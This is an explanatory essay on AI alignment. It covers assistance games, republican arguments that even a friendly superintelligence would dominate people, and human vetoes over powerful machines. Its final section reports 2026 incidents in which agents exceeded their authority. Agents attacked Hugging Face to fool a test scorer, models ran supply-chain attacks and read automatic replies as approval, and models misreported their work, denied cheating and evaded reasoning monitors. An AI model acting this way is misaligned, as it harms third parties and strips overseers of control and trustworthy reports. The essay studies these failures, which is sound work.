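Marta's agent learns from one person. A machine that served a whole society would have to learn from people who disagree and who know that it is learning from them. Suppose a machine sets an office's heating to the average of what two people seem to want. Ana wants 19 degrees and Ben wants 23, so the machine should choose 21. But either of them can shift the average by exaggerating. If Ana behaves as though she wanted 15, the average falls to 19 and she gets the temperature she wants.

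Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such games, so people's strategic behaviour may make it harder for the machine to learn what they want. They study one natural restraint on this behaviour. If the machine learns from what people do and not only from what they say, people have to sacrifice something to mislead it. Ana, for example, would have to sit in a cold office to convince it. This restraint works less well when the reward is large, since Ana might accept a week of shivering in return for years at 19 degrees.

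Even if everyone were honest, the machine would need a way to combine their wishes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If people and the machine all satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its goal must be a weighted sum of theirs:

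U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. He argued separately that they should be equal, but whoever chose them for a superintelligence would decide how much each person's wishes counted.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems, each following standards that the people concerned could agree on, rather than a single machine that adds up all of humanity's preferences. For example, copyright holders could veto a system that writes copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. This resembles the defined roles that Evans and colleagues propose and has the same weakness, since people would need enough power to enforce what they had agreed.

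### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are a poor target even for a machine that serves only one person. The assistance game keeps θ fixed, but people's preferences change as they learn, as they practise an art and come to appreciate it, and as they adapt to what they can get. Someone living under oppression, for example, may stop wanting what she can't have. A machine that assumed a fixed θ would treat each change as new evidence about what the person had wanted all along. If it instead aimed to satisfy the person's preferences at any one time, it might do better by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy, as in Chalmers's example of the superintelligence that changes people's values.

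Preferences can also have gaps. Someone choosing between two careers may prefer neither without being indifferent, since a slightly higher salary in one would not settle the choice. A reward function assigns each career a number, so one must rank above the other or the two must tie.

A defender of the assistance game could have the machine aim for what people would want if they were better informed. That works when someone is mistaken about the facts, but not when her values change, because neither her earlier nor her later self is necessarily better informed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes repairing the game by allowing preferences that leave some options unranked.

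Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have AI aim to be a good assistant. Such an assistant would not presume to know what its user values. It would help her make a hard choice without making it for her, and it would let her values develop without manipulating them. It might also refuse to harm other people on her behalf. It would still have to learn her preferences, but satisfying them would no longer define success. This fits how people judge human assistants, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant does when these aims conflict.

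The off-switch argument could still hold if U measured how good the assistance is instead of how well it satisfies the person's preferences, because the derivation works for any U that she can judge better than the machine can. But she is less clearly the better judge of how good the assistance is. A gambler knows that he wants to place another bet, but an assistant might know better than he does whether it should help him place it.

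### How companies train language models instead

Companies usually train language models in the three stages that Laidlaw and colleagues describe, not by solving assistance games. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, much of which records people solving problems. Next, engineers train it to imitate good answers that people have written. The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, the company trains a second model to predict which ones they will prefer, and the original model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

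Laidlaw and colleagues see two problems with the last stage of training. People can be fooled into approving a bad answer, so this stage may reward deception. It also usually scores one reply at a time, which discourages the model from asking a question now to give a better answer later. The researchers suggest training models on whole conversations with a simulated user whose task the model doesn't know at first. Another language model would judge whether the task had been completed, so fooling the user would not help, although fooling the judge still might.

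Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that human feedback teaches a model something closer to a standard for assistants than anyone's preferences, because companies ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. They regard this as a step in the right direction. But if most raters fail to notice some form of discrimination, the standard the model learns won't account for it either.

Models trained in the usual way do not reliably request clarification when they should. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models that handle images and text to request clarification whenever they were unsure what a description referred to. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to recognise their uncertainty or to turn it into a suitable question.

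*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to existing language models without retraining them. One of the researchers is Zhi-Xuan, the critic of preferences, who evidently still finds the game useful. Their system lists several things the user might mean, estimates how much asking a question would improve the result, and asks only if the gain exceeds the burden on the user. In a test of planning household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a system specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted first, which is sensible for laying a table but not for anything irreversible. The users in these tests were simulated by language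 models, so real users might be harder to understand.

Companies could also train assistants to ask useful questions without demanding more effort than the user is willing to spend, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does. Without some such method, more time to reason may not help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when they had more of it.

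## Whether a friendly superintelligence would still hold power over people

A machine in an assistance game lets people stop it only as long as it expects their decision to be better than its own. Suppose engineers did better and built a superintelligence that never stopped caring about people. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that once computers had control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and, with luck, as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people should not want this even if they were certain to be treated kindly, because they would still have an owner.

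### What Pettit means by domination

Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Pettit. On the definition Pettit gave in 1997, one party dominates another to the extent that these three things are true:

1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect some of the choices open to the other.

Power over someone is the capacity to interfere with them, even if it is never used. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Isaiah Berlin, who thought of freedom as the absence of interference, compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must also be no doorkeeper who could shut them. Pettit told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that the British crown did not always tax the American colonists without their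 consent, but that they saw its ability to do so as reason enough to revolt.

Pettit counts penalizing an option or misleading someone about it as interference, along with force. A superintelligence that chose what people read could therefore interfere in an election without tampering with ballots. Pettit also repeats Berlin's point that a prisoner does not become free by learning to enjoy prison. Likewise, people would not become free if a machine changed their values so that they liked their situation.

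Pettit first called power arbitrary if nothing forced its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as they judged them. Arbitrary power can still be predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to predict his master's moods and so stays out of trouble more and more often. He is better off but no less a slave. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled". In one of his examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her all evening without dominating her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the key back tomorrow.

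A person can therefore suffer interference without being dominated, as Andrea does, or be dominated without suffering interference, as the slave is. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this tradition to AI, says that the tradition makes freedom both more and less than an absence of interference.

Philosophers disagree about what stops power from being arbitrary. Some think publicly known rules are enough if they reliably constrain it. Others think the people subject to it must control it themselves, at least indirectly. A superintelligence's good intentions alone would not meet either standard. If it could not break published rules written by its makers, it might meet the first standard, but not the second.

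### Three kinds of friendly machine

Sparrow's argument has the following premises, condensed from a longer version by one of his critics:

1. People should want to be free.
2. They are not free if anything can interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. A superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if it were friendly.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

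Sparrow considers three kinds of machine that might be exceptions to the third premise. One interferes only for people's own good. He compares it to a benevolent dictator, whose subjects are free only as long as the dictator allows it. Pettit accepts interference that serves people's interests if they can effectively contest it. Suppose a machine closes every ski slope because skiing kills people. It may be right about the deaths, but if skiers have no way to get the decision reversed, it has replaced their view of their interests with its own.

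Another kind of machine would ask people what they want and then do it, as a civil service carries out the decisions of a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this idea but thinks it is not enough. In a republic, he writes, power has to be "hostage to reason". The government must justify its actions in terms citizens accept, and if they remain unconvinced, they must be able to stop it, by overthrowing it if necessary. A superintelligence could give excellent reasons, but nobody could overthrow it. The same objection applies to a machine that shares our intentions, because it could still act without us if we came to disagree.

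The third kind of machine would never turn against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. He thinks a machine that merely never wants to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, presumably because its design made it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow argues that such a machine may not count as an agent, and so as genuinely intelligent. He also doubts that engineers could impose such limits on a superintelligence. If they succeeded, he adds, they would also lock in any mistake in its idea of people's interests.

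The doubt about agency matters least, because a machine that cured diseases and could not want to hurt anyone would be welcome whether or not philosophers called it an agent. The doubt about locked-in mistakes is more serious, because a machine hardwired in 1800 to serve people's interests might still be enforcing that era's ideas about what was good for women. It would also be interpreting people's interests for them, which is what Pettit objects to in paternalism. To leave people free, engineers would have to hardwire the machine to accept people's decisions, including those it thought foolish.

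The third premise also assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Sparrow takes this assumption from his opponents, who worry about whether the machine will be friendly because they expect to be unable to restrain it. The assumption is fair to use against them, but the argument does not apply to a very intelligent machine that people could still stop.

### Looking a machine in the eye

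Pettit suggests an informal way to recognise domination, which he calls the eyeball test. Free people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference arising from an imbalance of power. The test concerns whether people have such a reason, whatever they feel. Someone too shy to meet her neighbour's gaze may still be free, while an employee whose boss can dismiss him at will is not free even if he stares the boss down.

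Sparrow points out that an AI is unlikely to have eyes, and that looking into its security cameras would probably not reassure people. He expects people to try to please it, as dogs try to please their owners, and to find it harder to make plans while wondering how it might react.

Every unequal relationship would fail the test without Pettit's condition about power. A patient defers to her surgeon because the surgeon knows more, and the condition excludes that kind of deference. If people had overwhelming evidence that a machine would never interfere with them, they would have little reason to flatter it, although it would still dominate them by Pettit's definition. He designed the test for dealings between humans, whose goodwill is never that certain.

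Some philosophers doubt that domination is a separate loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think talk of domination is an obscure way of describing how secure people are against interference. Suppose a government blocks one choice in a hundred, under laws its citizens can contest, while a friendly machine has a one in ten thousand chance of blocking any given choice. If only security matters, people are better off under the machine, because it is a hundred times less likely to block a given choice. Republican theorists answer that the aim is to reduce the master's power over people, rather than to improve the master's character.

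Even someone who cares only about interference has a reason to want control, because the one-in-ten-thousand figure is only an estimate of the machine's character. Voters who misjudge a government can remove it at the next election, but they may have no remedy if they misjudge a superintelligence. This reason weakens as the evidence about the machine improves, and with perfect evidence only Pettit's objection would remain.

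### Whether the same argument counts against God

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck compares developing superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly despite the risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. Similarly, if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad for people, nobody needs to calculate the chance of a hostile one. Not everyone agrees that a friendly one would be bad. Luck quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet".

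Luck then puts God in the place of the superintelligence. He means a being at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly machine, who may never have intervened in the world but could. By Sparrow's premises, people should not want such a being to exist. Anyone who does want God to exist, whether or not they believe in him, must therefore find a relevant difference between God and the machine or reject one of the premises. Luck looks for a difference in each of Sparrow's reasons:

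| Sparrow's point about the machine | Whether God is different |
|---|---|
| Acting for people's good does not make it any less a dictator | No. God knows better what is good for people, but they don't control what he does about it |
| It may consult people, but they can't overthrow it | No. God might consider people's wishes before flooding the world, but they could not remove him |
| If it cannot want to do harm, it may not be an agent | No. A perfectly good God can't want to do wrong, yet people usually regard him as an agent |
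| People can't look it in the eye as equals | No. The gap between people and God is even wider |

The third row suggests that an agent can be unable to want something, which supports counting the friendly machine as an agent. Luck adds that most people are agents even though they are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

Sparrow accepts that a machine unable to act against people's interests would leave them free. This may also help believers in God more than Luck allows, because a perfectly good God is unable to act wrongly. But the right thing to do may not always be in humanity's interests, so God would only nearly meet Sparrow's condition.

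#### Freedom to do terrible things

Luck finds no difference that helps, so he rejects the first premise. He thinks people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be while something could still intervene when it was right to do so. He imagines a future in which new technology makes people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack any alien civilisation that might build a superintelligence. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their own machine can act against their interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is better, even though the machine dominates people.

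He draws support from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing all of it would also destroy the intimacy and care that children need. But parents should choose the least dominating way of raising them they can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about parents by pointing out that a relationship can be good overall even if parts of it are not. Children's rights improved family life by reducing parents' arbitrary power. Luck's second future is likewise better because someone prevented a massacre, not because people had no control over whoever prevented it. People could have authorised the machine in advance to block attacks on other civilisations, much as Andrea authorised Bob to keep her key. Blocking those attacks would not take away any liberty that Pettit wants to protect,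 because he means liberties that everyone can exercise at once, and conquest is not one of them.

But if people can always overrule the machine, they can also do so for terrible reasons. People who had become corrupt could withdraw its authority before they attacked. Andrea's craving may pass within 24 hours, whereas a civilisation could stay corrupt for centuries.

The comparison with God is weaker as a reason to build a superintelligence. Anyone who hopes that God exists is hoping for a ruler who is good by definition, but a company that builds a superintelligence gets whatever its training produces. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and says that developing one may well be very bad. His argument shows at most that losing control to an ideal ruler could be worth accepting.

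### Hinton's machine mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on AI, has proposed building a ruler of roughly this kind. He told a conference in August 2025 that AI should have "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025). Hinton expects superintelligent systems to want to survive and to gain more control. He thinks they could control people as easily as an adult controls a three-year-old (Shibu, 2025), so trying to keep them submissive would fail. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said (Fortune, 2025).

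Under Hinton's proposal, a superintelligence would use its power for the weaker party, which could pass the welfare test. A mother who loves her child does not need a contract or a threat to keep feeding it. The proposal also allows for the possibility that people may be unable to restrain a superintelligence by force, which many plans for control rule out.

However, a baby controls its mother only in a loose sense. Its crying works only because she cares, which makes her the doorkeeper in Pettit's terms. Human babies are also protected by relatives, doctors and courts, who can intervene if the mother neglects them and are at least as powerful as she is. No one could intervene in this way if a superintelligence neglected people, except perhaps another superintelligence.

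A mother's power over her child is also easier to justify because it shrinks as the child learns to manage without her, and a good mother helps that happen. People would not become a superintelligence's equals unless they merged with it. A devoted machine might look after them like toddlers forever, forbidding risks such as mountaineering and motorcycles. Mothers can also be ruthless towards other people's children, so it would matter a great deal whom the machine regarded as its own.

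Hinton expects machines with the instinct to want to keep it, because they would not want people to die. A column in SaskToday quotes him as saying that "most of them" would keep it. If some did not, people's safety would depend on the caring machines being able to restrain the others. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training does not give machines the goals engineers choose, engineers might produce something that resembled maternal care in tests but differed from it in important ways.

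Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, suggests that a superintelligence might be kind without being designed that way. In his experience, the most intelligent people tend to be among the kindest, and a superintelligence might find cruelty and domination inefficient. He admits that nobody knows, because nobody has observed intelligence at that level. His suggestion resembles the Kantian view that Chalmers describes, and it has the same limit as Hinton's proposal. A machine that avoided domination because it was inefficient would still be able to interfere with people if its calculations changed.

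### A veto the machine honours and a veto it cannot override

Suppose people have a legal right to stop anything a superintelligence does. Their veto is honoured if the machine could ignore it but doesn't, and binding if the machine has no way around it. People might never notice the difference, because in either case the machine would stop whenever they told it to.

For Pettit, a machine that merely honours a human veto still dominates people, since the veto works only because the machine lets it. The off-switch game produces this kind of veto. A binding veto, which the machine cannot override, could satisfy him, depending on who holds it.

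| Arrangement | If the machine stops wanting to obey | Whether people are free, on Pettit's view |
|---|---|---|
| The machine honours everyone's veto | It can ignore them | No |
| The machine cannot override its owner's veto | Only the owner can stop it | No, because the owner can dominate everyone else |
| The machine cannot override a veto that everyone shares | People can stop it | Yes, if they can tell when to use it |

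The condition in the last row is hard to meet. A machine that could deceive people into never using their veto would not need to override it. Pettit counts deception as interference, so the machine would still have power over them.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether people could control a superintelligence that had a limited public role, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. He assumes that it tries to do its job, that the constitution lets people suspend or replace it, and that its authority expires unless they renew it. He argues that this formal right to override it is of little use unless people are also able to do so in practice.

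Politicians leave decisions about interest rates to experts at a central bank, but they can see whether inflation is on target and question the bank's leaders. If the bank is secretive, they can still replace its leaders. Rost expects such checks to fail together against a superintelligence, because they all depend on people being able to judge its work.

Rost considers several reasons why a superintelligence might accept correction. It might value being correctable, or it might decide that keeping people's trust helps it govern well. In either case, people would have a veto only as long as the machine chose to honour it. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be the kind of superintelligence he means. The remaining possibility is a design that makes escape impossible however capable the machine is, and Rost says nobody has demonstrated one.

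A binding veto may still be possible. Intelligence alone doesn't remove physical limits, and a system that can only submit mathematical proofs to a separate checking program has few ways to influence anyone. But a machine that ran power stations or advised governments would have many more. Rost suggests limiting a superintelligence to areas where people can judge the results, although he also explains why such limits tend to erode. Legislatures might give it new responsibilities because it had handled the old ones well, or approve its emergency actions after the fact. Even if each step were democratic, people could end up unable to manage without it.

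Rost also suggests having several superintelligences check one another. This would be safer than having one, but it would not by itself give people a binding veto. Rivalry between the superintelligences might protect people's independence for a long time, but people could not make that rivalry continue.

A veto can also be partly binding. Pettit holds that domination comes in degrees and lessens as interference becomes more difficult or dangerous for the stronger party. If a superintelligence ran on computers spread over twenty countries, each with its own guards and means of cutting the electricity, it would have more difficulty defying people than if one company controlled everything. It might get past these obstacles in unforeseen ways, but they would still leave people less exposed to its will.

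Pettit also says that the ability to interfere can vary with how comfortable someone is with interfering. A machine that found interference repugnant would then seem to have less power over people than an indifferent one. Yet in the same chapter he insists that a master's benevolence, however great, leaves others dependent on his will. The two claims fit together best if repugnance reduces a machine's power only when the machine can't set it aside. Whether people could be free alongside a friendly superintelligence then depends on whether engineers could make its repugnance that firm, which would be hardest with a machine able to redesign itself.

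Rost thinks Pettit's theory needs more work before it can settle such questions, because it assumes that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. The theory is already clear about cases where a machine obeys a human veto. It is less clear what control would mean if people could stop a machine but could not understand its reasons for acting, since they might block a vaccine programme as readily as a coup.

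Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Yudkowsky and Soares also oppose building a superintelligence, because they expect it to kill everyone. Sparrow would object even if it were kind, though he allows that people might have reason to accept life as a machine's pets if the alternatives were bad enough. His argument does not support stopping all AI research, because it applies only to machines that people could not stop, and it doesn't establish how capable such a machine would have to be.

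## What AI systems did in 2026 when they went beyond their instructions

People could still stop the AI agents that misbehaved in 2026, although in one case it took days. Those agents were far weaker than the machines Sparrow has in mind, but they are the best evidence so far on whether machines have the intentions their developers want. A company that can't keep an agent to its task has little reason to expect that a superintelligence would care about people as its makers intended.

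### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The new model was meant to handle harder tasks with less human help, both in ChatGPT and in the company's programming tool, Codex. On 28 September, about two weeks after Altman joined the calls for a slower pace, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan because of its own test results.

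The tests showed that GPT-6.1 Astra could carry on with a task without asking the user for permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI calls this a problem of "scope authorization". The model was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

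The two faults are worse together. Suppose Marta's agent finds its own software too slow and sends her patients' records to an outside statistics service. If it tells her, she can apologise to the hospitals and forbid it to do so again. But if it reports that it ran the analysis itself, she won't know the records were sent and can't do either.

The same model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. In a hypothetical case, an agent meets 100 obstacles, of which 90 are ordinary, such as a crashed program, and ten are deliberate limits, such as a locked folder. If it gets past half of each kind, it clears 45 ordinary obstacles and breaks five limits. If training makes it persistent enough to get past 90 per cent of each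 kind, it clears 81 and breaks nine. The company wants the 36 extra successes without the four extra violations, so the agent has to learn to tell the two kinds apart. A training score that counts only completed tasks does not reward it for doing so.

OpenAI said it would investigate the cause of the decline. Neither Digital Trends nor Rai gives rates, so the decline may have been small. But it shows that a more capable version of a model can be worse at staying within its instructions than the previous one.

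### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Investigators know much more about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to break into an assigned program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

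According to The Decoder, OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

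They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most had several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
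| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the investigators asked for a single main motive, the answer was the scorer for about 60 of the agents and solutions or records for about 30.

The agents tried to fool the scorer because many of them could not pass honestly. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents worked out the right answers within hours, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they attacked another company to get around that check. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

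Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged the same limit and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it.

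Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the other agents. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this. If so, the agents had learned to collaborate as OpenAI intended, but also did so where OpenAI did not want them to.

The counts of motives are only rough. Three people could not read so much text, so they left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. They had no time to check its classifications closely and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Knowing the latter would help most in judging the risk of a doomsday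 outcome.

### Attacks that nobody requested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-6 Astra before its public release. It gave the model a security task in a simulation that included an imitation of the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task. In such an attack, someone tampers with software that other people will install.

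| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. No real system was at risk. AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity, so the figures reflect the model's own tendencies, and ordinary customers would see such attacks less often. AISI says the main weakness of its results is that the model may have detected the simulation and changed its behavior. A model might behave better if it suspects it is being tested, or worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

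The rates also combine willingness with skill. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had both attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, with Sol succeeding in 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 73 per cent, AISI would have got almost exactly the same results. Skill probably isn't the whole explanation, since AISI found that Astra also engaged in a range of unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models. But the jump from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent doesn't show that bad intentions increased fivefold.

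Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Those cases are hard to explain as honest misunderstandings.

In another AISI test, agents attacking a simulated network had access to the real internet so that they could download tools. In ten of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could and could not use the internet, and AISI regards this as a possible contributing cause.

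### OpenAI's evidence of improvement

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, which seems to contradict AISI's results. OpenAI modelled a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model would overstep when its task was difficult or impossible. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that, without additional safeguards, Sol overstepped 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

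A larger simulation used 54,218 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says the simulation produced 34 serious warnings about Astra and 73 about Sol. Astra's were for actions that included using a password it had extracted to read Slack messages and disabling a safeguard on live software. Astra also triggered more warnings than Sol for searching for passwords. Its rate was about six serious warnings per 10,000 tasks. At that rate, a company that gave its agents a million such tasks a day would get more than 600 serious warnings each day.

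OpenAI chose its own tests for a model it wanted to sell, but its results and AISI's can both be right. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had spent weeks studying, so it could expect good results on similar cases. AISI put Astra in a different situation. It says that a full assessment also has to find failures that earlier models never showed, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Even a perfect result can miss rare failures. If OpenAI ran 300 cases, a model that oversteps 1 per cent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of a clean record.

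But OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, so its tests are not just marketing. Its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes from the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those in which it worked as an agent. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI therefore seems to have had more success in keeping the model within its scope than in making it candid.

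### Misreading, scoring or opposing

There are three possible explanations for why these agents went beyond their instructions. They may have misunderstood what they were allowed to do, they may have been pursuing a high score by any means that worked, or they may have had aims opposed to people's. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should expect to see |
|---|---|
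| Misread instructions | Agents believe that they have permission, and clearer wording stops them |
| Pursuit of a score | Agents overstep mostly when they can't succeed honestly, and try to fool whatever grades them |
| Opposed aims | Agents work against people even when it does nothing for the task, and hide this from them |

Misreading explains some of the cases, but not all. It may have contributed to AISI's incident on the real internet, and it fits some of Astra's attacks after the automatic reply. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack on outside targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope. At Hugging Face, many agents noted that they were exceeding their authority and went ahead anyway.

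The pursuit of a score fits the evidence best. Agents with impossible tasks started the Hugging Face incident, and nearly all the agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled were interested in the scorer. Milder forms of the same behaviour appear elsewhere. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in a set of AISI's hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as doing something prohibited or out of scope to achieve the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often did not admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

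OpenAI calls the main model in the Hugging Face attack its "highly-persistent internal model". The name suggests the same tension between persistence and restraint that Jain described in GPT-6.1 Astra, but a name is weak evidence, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the model.

The agents showed little sign of aims opposed to people's. They worked hard to deceive automatic checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak evidence that the agents were trying to deceive humans. In the clearest cases, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes in Hugging Face's files. The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which makes it more believable as a record of their aims.

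Their behaviour also matches only part of Bostrom's list of useful means. Two thirds of the sampled agents sought more computers or passwords, as he would predict. But one coordinator asked a volunteer to agree to "permadeath", and some agents accepted experiments that could end their own runs, which an agent trying to survive would presumably have refused.

This evidence depends on reading what the models write as they reason, and their written reasoning may become less informative. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested. OpenAI had already said in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that developers needed ways to audit a model beyond examining its reasoning.

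### Early signs or repaired faults

If the Hugging Face agents were pursuing a score, they are a good example of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training does not install the goals developers choose. OpenAI wanted to learn how well the agents could hack, but the agents were trying to pass. They showed no sign of aiming to harm Hugging Face, but they gave very little weight to its ownership of its computers when a better score seemed available. Soares worries about the same indifference on a far larger scale. A much more capable agent with this habit would also have a reason to act against people directly, since people decide how to score it and can take the score away.

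Thorstad's objection about severity still applies. Cheating on a test is far less severe than sacrificing humanity for a better mark. Even at Hugging Face, one agent that could have deleted or restarted the company's machines decided not to on ethical grounds, though it continued with the rest of the attack. Most of the tests also put the models in extreme situations, with filters off, a hacking task to complete and sometimes no honest way to succeed.

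The more hopeful reading is that these are ordinary engineering faults that companies are finding and fixing while the damage is still limited. OpenAI studied the Hugging Face attack, built a test from it, and by September had a model that passed. When the next version got worse, OpenAI did not release it. On 20 September another of its models, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor alerted the company within 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Hugging Face had needed about two days after the first serious intrusion to shut out the last agents.

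This reading holds in the long run only if companies correct faults faster than the models become able to do damage. Mowshowitz thinks they are falling behind, because tests grow more misleading as models improve, so a model that gets the same results as its predecessor may be worse. He could be right, but the test results can't show whether he is.

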